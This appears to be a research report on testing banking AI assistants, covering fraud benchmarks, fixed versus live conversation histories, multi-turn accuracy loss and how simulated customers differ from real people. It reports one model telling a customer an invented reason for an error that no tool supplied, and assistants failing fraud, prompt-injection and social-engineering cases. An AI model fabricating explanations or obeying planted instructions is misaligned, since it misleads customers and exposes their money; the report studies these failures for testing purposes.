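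Ten of the 90 core cases work this way, as do the 17 longer ones. They depend heavily on the author's judgement, because no field in the account records marks the admission as important, so somebody who understands fraud has to decide that it should block the transfer. Pai and Xian plan to run the ten core cases with only the latest message, to test whether the earlier part of the conversation makes the difference.

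### Results from four assistants

Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the 107 cases safely, followed by Nemotron-3 Ultra with 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b with 49.5%. The table adds up the four assistants' results for each type of fraud.

| Type of case | What the assistant has to do | Safe results |
|---|---|---|
| Money mule | Refuse to help launder money or move it for others | 5 of 36 (14%) |
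| Longer attempts | Keep earlier warning signs in mind | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Authorised payment scam | Protect a genuine customer whom a criminal has persuaded to pay | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| First-party fraud | Notice that a customer's claim contradicts the account | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Stolen personal details | Ask for more than basic identity details before risky actions | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Account takeover | Keep stolen credentials from giving control of an account | 24 of 36 (67%) |
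| Synthetic identity | Apply eligibility rules to invented customers | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Prompt injection | Treat instructions inside records or messages as mere text | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Social engineering | Resist false authority and urgency | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Data theft | Reveal records only to people entitled to them | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Card fraud | Keep freezes, locks and PIN rules in place | 30 of 36 (83%) |

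The assistants did best on the card cases, perhaps because a lock or a freeze is visible in the records. They did worst on the money mule cases, where each transfer can look ordinary. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best assistant overall, handled only one of the nine mule cases safely.

Each assistant attempted each case only once. If the results were independent samples, the difference between two assistants would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so only the best and the worst clearly differ. The complete results also leave out the strongest models.

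The grading is another weakness. GPT-5.4 Nano played the caller and also judged the conversations. Pai and Xian warn that such a judge can pass a conversation in which the assistant took a forbidden action or revealed something before refusing. They have designed a program to check the tool calls and account changes directly but did not use it for these results, so the true rates could be lower.

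In these runs, the search tool gave the assistants the policy documents relevant to the case. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to imperfect searching. However, only 21 of the 107 cases specify which documents they depend on, and the drop is barely larger than the margin of error. Searching probably makes the task harder, as it did in τ-Banking, but this comparison cannot show how much harder.

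### Fixed facts and different customers

A test writer can fix the facts of a case and still let the customer's behaviour vary. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 132 customer service cases in *PersonaChatBench* this way. They took the policies and customers' identities from ABCD, the collection of online shop conversations, and wrote the deciding facts, the tools' responses and the correct outcomes by hand. In 71 cases the assistant must approve or refuse a request according to a rule, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. In the rest, the customer misremembers a fact (12), must prove their identity first (10), or can change the correct action by insisting (5).

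A simulated customer then plays each case once with each of eight hand-written personas, such as one who gives up early and one who wants to know the reason for every decision. A neutral customer also plays each case three times for comparison, so one hand-written case yields 11 conversations. The persona conversations for a case start from the same first reply by the assistant, and the policy and the correct outcome stay the same.

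Most cases originally had two versions, one with a policy that let the assistant offer to pass a refused request to a manager and one without. In a pilot with one model, the customer's manner changed the result only when the policy included this option, so the researchers mostly kept those versions. They also kept the eight personas because they had affected the results or left important needs unmet.

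This selection makes the suite good at finding problems but probably exaggerates how much manner matters in general. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not describe customer service as a whole. Because they piloted the cases on a single model, they may also have dropped some in which manner would have affected other models.

The full study covered 20 models, 14 of which had full transcripts and the same simulator and judges. On average, these 14 completed 72.5% of the neutral conversations correctly. Completion fell by 7.5 percentage points with customers who wanted the reason and by 7.2 with those who gave up early. The assistants' decisions hardly changed, and were wrong in 8.3% of neutral conversations and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the various personas. The conversations differed mainly in how they ended. Customers who gave up early often left before the assistant could take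 a callback number and notify a manager, while customers who wanted the reason stayed and asked questions the assistant could not answer.

In one case, the shop has removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. With the customer who wanted to know why, all 20 models correctly restored the service, but 17 responded to the question by passing the case to a manager, although the policy was to close it. With the neutral customer, 19 of the 20 completed the case correctly all three times.

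Whether the 17 really failed depends on the policy. Deng and colleagues added some rules that the shop's guidelines only implied, such as offering a manager after a refusal, so a different author might have accepted the hand-off. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the three that closed the case, but it told the customer that the mistake had happened during an update, which no tool had reported. The task-completion rules did not penalise it for making this up.

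### What needs an author

Neither team reports how long its cases took to write. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, list what a single case requires: instructions for the customer, account records, the correct sequence of tool calls, and a check that the correct result is consistent and reachable. If each case took two hours, one expert would need eight weeks to write FraudBench's 150 cases and about 32 weeks to write the 598 needed to test Ryt Bank's 0.5% limit. The finished cases can also contain errors, and Keren and colleagues note that a review found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench.

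Hand-written suites are therefore better for finding faults than for measuring error rates. Even a perfect score on FraudBench's 107 cases would show with 95% confidence only that an assistant fails fewer than 2.8% of similar cases. Like a score on τ-Banking, it would not show how many customers are at risk.

Generated cases can also be hard. Keren and colleagues reverse the usual order of work with software that first samples plausible sequences of tool calls, then has a language model invent a customer and records to fit each one. The software then makes the customer vaguer and adds misleading records. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 82% to 94% of the original τ²-Bench tasks but only 28% to 61% of the new ones. The new tasks also covered more than twice as many combinations of tools.

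Software can generate cases close to a policy's limits. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that talks to an assistant, extracts rules from its replies and writes tests for both sides of each rule. In one example, a bank allows only one increase in a card's cash machine limit every 24 hours. Depending on the field, 63% to 83% of the tests were valid and had expected results that followed from the assistant's written instructions, documents or tools. The tests found all eight faults that the researchers planted in an airline's assistant, but only four of eight in a shop's.

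The system works only if the assistant usually follows its policy. If the assistant consistently stated the wrong limit, the tests would expect the wrong limit too. A bank can avoid this problem by starting from its own rules. Once an expert has confirmed a limit, a program can generate requests just above and below it.

Experts can also write one original case and have a model produce variants. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method for financial assistants. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the originals for 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. Language models helped expand these into 856 cases, which security experts checked by hand. The suite also has 107 legitimate requests.

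Human authors seem hardest to replace when the correct action depends on what the conversation implies, as with the payroll admission, or when a customer's claim is dishonest but breaks no explicit rule. They also seem hardest to replace for frauds that the bank's investigators have only just discovered, because a language model is unlikely to know about them. For limits, delays and differences in customers' manner, the bank's experts can save time by confirming the rule and checking a sample of the generated cases.

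## Whether earlier turns should be fixed or played out live

About half of the messages a banking assistant must consider are assistant turns. Someone else wrote those turns in a fixed history, whereas in a live test the assistant writes them and the simulated customer reacts to them.

The two designs therefore measure different things. Suppose a conversation can reach its last step through many possible histories, and an assistant left to itself produces history *h* with probability P(*h*). Its success rate in live conversation is

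Σ P(*h*) × P(success | *h*), summed over all histories,

where P(success | *h*) is the chance that it handles the last step correctly after that history. A fixed history measures this chance for one *h* that the author chose. Every assistant gets the same input and there is one right answer, but the tested assistant might hardly ever produce that history itself. A live test covers the whole sum, including histories in which the assistant has already made a mistake. However, no two runs are alike, and a lower score may come from worse histories, worse handling of them or an awkward simulated customer.

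Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMemGym* that fixed histories can mislead developers. They tested how well assistants remember facts about a user that change over a long series of chats. Ten memory set-ups, all using the same language model, answered questions after their own conversations and again after conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. The set-up that did best on its own conversations came fourth on GPT-4.1's, though the scores were close, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. They also tested eight plain language models, six of which scored nearly the same both ways. A fixed history may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, but riskier for tuning the parts of an assistant that decide what to store.

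### One transfer in both designs

The transfer for Jane's lunch can show four ways in which an assistant uses context. The table adds some messages to the original conversation.

| Use of context | Customer's message | Correct result | What the fixed history leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a missing field | "RM500" | Jane's details, 500.00, "Lunch" | Which questions the assistant would have asked to get this far |
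| Reference | "Send the same person RM20 for coffee" | Jane's details, 20.00, "Coffee" | Whether the assistant's own messages would have made "the same person" unclear |
| Correction | "Sorry, make it RM50" | 50.00, with the other fields unchanged | Whether the assistant would already have submitted a request for RM500 |
| Change of subject and back | "How many favourites can I save?", then "OK, RM500" | The original transfer, complete | Whether the assistant would have dropped the transfer while answering |

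If the assistant under test would have asked for the account number and the amount together, most customers would have given both at once instead of sending "RM500" on its own. The fixed case still tests whether the assistant can combine details from several messages, which it will need to do when a customer answers only half of a question. But it gives the assistant no credit for a shorter conversation, and the assistant may fail in a situation that its customers rarely meet. The testers could write a second history with the combined question, but then the two assistants would no longer be tested on the same case.

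How the assistant should handle the correction depends on what it has already done. If it has not submitted anything, it only has to change the amount. If a request for RM500 is waiting for the customer's approval, it has to replace that request rather than add a second one, or the customer may approve both. A fixed history can include only one of these situations. In a live test with a working simulation of the bank, the situation depends on when the assistant submits the request, and a program can check that exactly one payment of RM50 went out.

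Fixed histories work best for testing the change of subject. At Ryt Bank, the question about favourites goes to the FAQ component, and "OK, RM500" then has to go back to the payment component. A fixed case tests this return, whereas in a live run the customer might never ask about favourites, just as a simulated fraudster might never admit that the money is someone else's payroll.

One compromise is to script the customer's messages and let the assistant write its own replies, but the later messages may then not fit those replies. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied conversations where people ask questions about a text. When they replaced the original answers with a model's own, 23% of the later questions no longer worked. In 44% of these, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything clear. Others no longer fitted the conversation, or now had a different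 correct answer.

The models tested were far weaker than today's, but better models would not remove the problem. In 37% of the broken references, the model had given a different, equally correct answer to an open question. A bank would have the same problem if the scripted customer replied "the second one" after the assistant had listed the accounts in a different order. Scripted messages are safer if each makes sense on its own, such as "Make the transfer to Jane RM50".

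Li and colleagues also had people talk to four systems live, in 1,446 conversations. The system that ranked third with fixed histories ranked last in the live conversations, and the 2.3-point gap between the top two almost disappeared.

### Whose replies are in the history

Recent experiments suggest that an assistant often performs worse with its own earlier replies in the conversation history than with someone else's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did better when the researchers deleted the models' own earlier replies. When the history instead contained replies from the original conversations, the models did better if those replies were kept. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models' results on the same tasks with and without their earlier replies. In 34 model-task pairs, the model succeeded only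 without the replies, and in five it succeeded only with them.

Replacing the assistant's earlier replies can improve or worsen a model's performance, depending on the task. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded user messages and replaced the assistant's replies with neutral text. All five models improved on tasks that required tool calls, but four got worse at writing code. The quality of the fixed replies also matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) used GPT-5.5's replies as a fixed history and found that a strong history can help a model keep track of the user's constraints, while a weaker one may help little or mislead the model.

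If the earlier assistant messages in a test suite are polished, a clumsy assistant will probably score higher than it should. A bank can reduce this bias by running its assistant live, saving the conversations and having experts choose where to cut them. These conversations will contain the assistant's own habits, including its mistakes. They will go out of date when the assistant changes, so the bank would have to replace some of them with each major version.

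### What several turns and changing requests cost

The best-known evidence that models do worse over several turns comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 600 tasks that a model could do from a single message and split each into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran 15 models ten times on each task, and performance fell by 39% on average. On tasks that required tool calls, GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.7% to 62.9%.

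Models that got all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. When the pieces came over several turns, models often answered before they had all the information and then relied too heavily on that answer. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task (the 90th and 10th percentiles) also more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even with the temperature of both the assistant and the simulated user set to zero.

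Performance did not fall on translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, since each part could be translated separately. A balance check followed by a question about a fee is similar. A transfer whose fields arrive one by one is closer to the tasks where performance fell.

All 15 models are now outdated, and the researchers deliberately gave them no advice about incomplete requests. Ryt Bank's instruction to ask for missing fields should prevent some premature answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also disputes that the models lack the ability. It attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports a method that greatly reduces the loss.

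Newer models still have the problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on adapted versions of 414 of the same tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and some small older ones. They scripted the user's messages and let each model write its own replies. In some versions, the user proposed a change and then either confirmed or withdrew it. In another, the user sent two messages that only clarified a detail. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

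| Version of the task | All tasks | Tool calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% | 45.6% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying messages | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| Spread out, with a change the user accepts | 49.9% | 41.8% |
| Spread out, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% | 40.9% |

Across all tasks, a change that the user raised and then rejected did the most harm. A bank's suite should therefore include a customer who asks "Could I make it RM50?" and then decides to leave the transfer at RM500. But for tool calls, a change did little more harm than two clarifying messages, so a bank that tests only corrections could blame them for harm partly caused by the conversation's length.

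The large drop for tool calls may be partly due to the scoring. Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply, so a model could fail if it made a correct call earlier and did not repeat it. Laban and colleagues instead ended a conversation as soon as the model got the answer right.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated the kinds of change more clearly. They put a task with a known answer at the end of a conversation and worked backwards, writing earlier messages in which the user leaves out a detail, gives a different value or asks for a related task. Only the last answer counts, so the original answer key still works. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The separate effects were very uneven:

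| Two changes of one kind | GPT-5.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Details revealed later | 96.0% |
| Values corrected | 97.0% |
| Switches to a different task | 87.5% |

The first two results are too close to tell apart, but switching tasks clearly lowered accuracy. Models did even worse when further details or corrections followed the switch. For a bank, it is therefore more important to test whether the assistant can handle a change of subject and a return to the transfer than whether it can handle a corrected amount. Restating everything the user currently wanted raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database questions after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. An assistant that summarises the transfer after an interruption might benefit in the same way. Most of the models in this study, including GPT-5.5, now have successors, so a bank would need to check the sizes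 of these effects on the model it uses.

A fully live test gives similar but less certain results. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) had a simulated user make an incomplete request and then two follow-up requests that depended on the earlier conversation. Across 2,620 such conversations, the best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, fulfilled 69.6% of the requests but fulfilled all three in only 39.8% of conversations. Its success rate was 74.7% on the opening request, 65.4% on the next and 68.6% on the last. All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request.

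The follow-ups were different requests, though, and may have been harder. This is a drawback of the live test, whereas the studies with scripted users could put the same task in every version. The model judge was also given only the part of the conversation that belonged to each request, so it could mark an assistant down for correctly reusing an earlier result. None of the four studies covers banking, and together they support testing several turns more strongly than any particular estimate of the loss.

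### Several continuations from one opening

Testers can also let the assistant play out the start of a conversation live and then try several continuations from the same point. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that does this in four steps.

1. The assistant and a simulated customer hold a complete conversation. Before each customer message, the system saves the conversation and the state of the tools and database.
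2. A language model picks the customer message that would most affect the assistant's behaviour if it were different.
3. A language model writes three alternatives that should keep the customer's goal, and a program chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original.
4. The system restores the saved state, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue live.

In the transfer to Jane, the shared opening could end with the assistant asking for the amount. One customer then answers "RM500", another asks about the daily limit, and a third writes "Same as last time". The assistant has written its own side of the opening, and the branches differ only after the saved point.

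The IBM team tried this on τ-bench's airline and online shop and on the phone company from τ²-Bench, which average about 93 tasks each. Every task got 12 conversations. With branching, eight were complete and four continued from a saved point. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, averaged over the three companies. Token counts include only what the assistant wrote.

| Method | Failed conversations per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
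|---|---|---|
| 12 complete conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches, customer continues as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| Branches with alternative messages | 15.8 | 80 |
| Branches with the least similar alternative | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone used fewer tokens but found failures in fewer tasks, because the continuations resembled conversations the team already had. The different customer messages made up for this. Finding three more failing tasks is a small gain, but 12 complete conversations had already exposed most of the tasks that could fail.

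On the airline tasks, a branch used 19.6% fewer assistant tokens than a complete conversation. After accounting for choosing and writing the new messages, the total saving was about 16%. A bank might save more, since many of its conversations begin with the same identity check. But the main experiments used GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both outdated, and an assistant that fails less often may need more branches before a failure appears.

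Someone also has to check that the stored correct result still applies after a message is changed. In one example, an airline customer originally has no proof of travel insurance. The new message supplies a confirmation number, and the assistant cancels the booking even though the airline's records show no insurance. This is a real fault because the assistant should have trusted the records. If the new message had changed what the customer wanted, the stored result would have been wrong. A model judge classified 25% of the new messages as not pursuing the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the original ones. Branching therefore did not make this problem worse, but both rates are high enough that each failure needs to be reviewed.

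The system looks for messages that might cause trouble, so the failure rate in the branches does not estimate the rate in live service. Branches from one opening also share any early mistake, so a bank should calculate pass^k from complete, independent conversations.

### Histories, cuts and repeats

A fixed history has to go back at least to the earliest message that the reference answer depends on. In the "RM500" example, that is the customer's first message. Testers can find this point by removing the oldest messages one at a time until a person could no longer give the correct answer. They can also add a few irrelevant exchanges to a copy of the case. If the assistant passes the short version and fails the long one, the added length probably caused the failure.

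Varied histories seem to matter more than very long ones. When Laban and colleagues split tasks into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became unreliable at two, and further splitting made little difference. In the study by Tack and colleagues, each additional change to the request tended to lower accuracy. A bank could therefore give most cases two to four customer messages, vary what changes from one message to the next, and keep a smaller number of cases near Ryt Bank's ten-turn limit.

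When testers cut a long conversation into several cases, as in ALMITA, each case needs the earlier tool results and the state of the accounts as well as the messages. Otherwise it will have the same weakness as the judging in ToolTurns. Cutting also hides how errors accumulate over a conversation. An assistant that gets each of five steps right 98% of the time would score 98% on the separate cases, but would complete only about 90% of the conversations if its errors were independent and it never recovered. Five cases from one conversation are also not independent, so they count for less than five towards the 598 cases needed to test Ryt Bank's stricter error limit.

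As with τ-Banking, a single live run can be misleading. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the US bank Capital One that covers services such as flights and hotels, considered three runs of each task. The best model succeeded in at least one run on 61.3% of tasks and in all three on 41.1%, so the outcome varied between runs on about a fifth of the tasks.

The number of repeats needed depends on how often the fault occurs. If an assistant fails a task with probability *f*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *r* runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*r*. For a task that fails one time in ten, that chance is 34% with four runs and 72% with 12, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. Claude 4.5 Opus cost $4.36 per conversation on τ-Banking, so running all 97 tasks 29 times would cost about $12,300.

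A bank could run most tasks four times and save the 29 runs for tasks where a failure would lose a customer's money. If it only wants an average success rate, running 400 different tasks once each will give a more precise estimate than running 100 tasks four times each, because repeats of one task tend to have the same result.

### Which faults each design can reveal

Fixed histories work best for catching errors in a single step, such as a wrong account number, a forgotten purpose or an interrupted transfer that goes to the wrong component. They cannot show that an assistant asks too many questions or submits a transfer too early, and they test whether it recovers from its own mistakes only if the author thought of those mistakes and wrote them into the history.

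Live conversations can reveal all of these, and branching can show whether a success depended on one convenient answer from the customer. A bank whose assistant moves money needs live tests before launch and fixed cases for every later change. When a live conversation fails, the testers can cut it just before the first wrong step, have an expert write the correct step, and add the result to the fixed suite.

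## Whether simulated customers behave like real ones

A simulated customer can break its instructions, for example by inventing an account number, and the assistant may then fail through no fault of its own. It can also follow its instructions but behave unlike a real customer. Suppose the instructions contain a name, a postcode and the fact that a card is missing. A simulated customer may put all three in a polite first message, whereas many people would type "lost my card" and wait for questions. Only the shorter message tests whether the assistant asks for the details it needs.

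### Errors in following instructions

Checking whether a simulated customer followed its instructions requires only the instructions and the conversation, so several teams have done it. Among the studies with human reviewers, the one on τ-Banking found the lowest rate of critical errors, four in 194 conversations. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%.

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. The reviewers looked for departures from the instructions, misuse of the customer's tools and unnatural or inconsistent replies. They called an error critical if it prevented the assistant from completing the task, and benign otherwise. Errors of either kind appeared in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop's and 16% of the phone company's.

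Two newer projects cover other languages. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) translated the same three sets of tasks into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) made a Japanese version in which the customers also have Japanese names and addresses and pay in yen. Both teams used a language model to label the errors.

| Study | Tasks | Who labelled the errors | What counted | Conversations affected |
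|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | τ-Banking | Two people | An error that could make even a perfect assistant fail | 2% |
| Barres and colleagues | Airline | Two people | An error that prevents completion | 13% |
| | Shop | | | 12% |
| | Phone company | | | 6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | All three, in English | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A departure from the customer's goal, or an error with no way back | 21% |
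| | All three, in five other languages | | | 22% to 31% |
| Yano and colleagues | Airline, in Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol | A failed conversation that the judge blamed on the customer | 2% or 3% |
| | Shop, in Japanese | | | 5% or 11% |
| | Phone company, in Japanese | | | Under 1% |

The two figures for each Japanese set come from two different assistants.

Language only partly explains the high error rates in Southeast Asian languages. Nguyen and colleagues found a rate of 21% even in English, while human reviewers had found critical errors in 6% to 13% of conversations on tasks from the same family. Nguyen and colleagues used a different model to play the customer and a model instead of human reviewers to label the errors, so either change could explain the difference. Within their study, where both stayed the same, switching from English raised the rate by 1 to 10 percentage points.

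The simulated customers' error rates are no higher in Japanese than in English, but the Japanese rates count a narrower set of errors. For those rates, GPT-5.6 Sol examined only failed conversations and gave each a single cause, so a customer's error did not count if the assistant succeeded anyway. Yano and colleagues still suspect that their simulated customer followed its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

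A bank needs to know how many failures the simulated customer caused. When GLM-5.2 was the assistant in the Japanese shop, 63 of 342 conversations failed, and the judge attributed 36 of those failures to the simulated customer. Counting all 63 against the assistant would more than double its measured failure rate.

Translation can also introduce errors into the test. When Yano and colleagues translated the shop tasks with the other project's method, about 55 of 342 conversations failed for reasons the judge attributed to the test, compared with about five in their own version. In some of these failures, the database had the customer's name in English letters, but the customer gave it in Japanese script. Nguyen and colleagues left out Malay because they had too few native speakers to review it. A Malaysian bank would therefore have to measure error rates for its own customers' mix of languages.

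### Shoppers in four countries

Testing whether simulated customers act like people requires having people do the same tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, published in January 2026, about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chatted with the assistant of τ-bench's online shop. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout. The researchers chose 18 tasks by running the whole set five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant got written instructions for four tasks, with hints about personality removed, and wrote as they normally would.

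Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the assistant's success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, so the averages were fairly close, but there were larger gaps at some levels of difficulty. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded in three of five simulations, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The researchers combine these gaps into one number:

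calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The error was 15.1 points for the American participants.

Chance probably explains part of this. An assistant that succeeds at a task 31% of the time will still fail five times in a row 16% of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks may have had unlucky runs. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tasks at 60%. The average for the whole set was 68%, so these tasks would probably have scored slightly higher in a second round of simulations, not much lower. But each level had only three tasks.

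The differences between groups of speakers matter more for a bank.

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
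| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained clear after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

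The assistant took the right action with the wrong details more often for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%). The study does not establish why, and it cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups, because all the participants in one American group were white and all those in the other were Black. Still, a bank that tested only with simulated customers would get a single success rate and have no reason to suspect such a gap.

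The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human participants. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with participants. Participants caused 62% of the failures in their own conversations, for instance by leaving out part of the task. They may have made more mistakes than real customers would, because someone working from a sheet of instructions can forget a request, while a customer who has lost a card is unlikely to forget why they got in touch.

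The assistant's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a bank changed the customer model between tests of two versions of its assistant, it could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the assistant.

### A larger comparison

Two months later, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a study with 451 Americans and all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. Three separate groups of participants did each task once, producing 495 conversations. The assistant was GPT-5.2, and 31 language models also played the customer. The assistant succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.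 It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

A simulated customer can make the assistant's job easier than a real one does. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier but does not know the order number. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The identity check failed and the participant had to try again. When later asked to identify the order, the participant answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the human participant.

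Across all tasks, GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in similar ways.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach, as in "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers the assistant's success rate, and one covers the ratings customers gave afterwards. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

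More encouragingly for testers, a simulated customer can give about the right success rate even if it does not write like a real one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. But its index was only 60.3, among the lowest of the 31, because its messages did not resemble people's.

Simulated customers match real ones less well in their ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on whether they would use it again, so a bank cannot use simulated customers' satisfaction to predict real customers' satisfaction. People's opinions have limits too, since they judged the assistant successful in 71% of the conversations that had failed the database check. Some may have accepted a good alternative solution, but others probably did not notice that the assistant had changed the wrong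 record.

The comparison may also understate how difficult people can be. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had not played their part properly or had filled in the survey carelessly. This filtering may also have removed some of the least cooperative participants.

### Applying these results to bank customers

Neither study included a bank. Participants returned imaginary purifiers and changed imaginary flights, with none of their own money at stake. A customer who sees an unknown payment of RM1,000 is probably more upset than any of them were, and may be more careful about the details. Banks also serve older customers and customers who mix languages, and the larger study did not cover either group separately.

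The finding that real customers write less than simulated ones is the most likely to apply to banks, because Nubank observed it when it compared real and simulated chats. The finding that simulated customers are easier to serve is less certain. The average failure rate across the four versions of Nubank's assistant was almost the same with both kinds of customer (about 38%), although Nubank's tasks, simulators and scoring differed from τ-bench's.

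### Telling the model to act more like a person

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the simulated customer's instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, the researchers told GPT-4o to use polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4 to 6 points for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city brought it 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but 8.6 points further from Kenyan ones.

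Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini fuller instructions, based on what they had learned from people, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. A bank that rewrites these instructions needs to compare the results with real conversations again, because correcting one habit can exaggerate another.

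### Adding difficult customers

Another approach is to make some simulated customers deliberately hard to serve, rather than modelling the average customer. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, chose four kinds of behaviour from marketing research and real chats with AI: asking for services that do not exist, wandering off topic, losing patience, and sending very short and unfinished messages.

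If the model is simply told to be difficult, it could leave out what the customer wants, and then no assistant could succeed. Shim and colleagues therefore split the customer's goal into separate facts, and a second model tracks which ones the customer has passed on. If the customer tries to leave before giving them all, the software makes sure the remaining facts come out first. Other parts of the software add the difficult behaviour. For example, the customer is more likely to get angry each time the assistant reports a failure or takes too long, and once angry, the customer keeps a hostile tone.

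The table gives success rates on 157 τ-bench tasks, with four attempts at each.

| Customer | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Goes off topic | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Impatient | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 45.4% | 39.3% |

Going off topic did the most harm, which fits the earlier evidence that models lose track when a user switches tasks. Combining two behaviours was worse still, with GPT-4.1 mini's success rate falling to 33.8% when customers were both impatient and off topic. The test's 30-step limit may explain part of the drop, because off-topic customers use up steps complaining when the assistant ignores their remarks.

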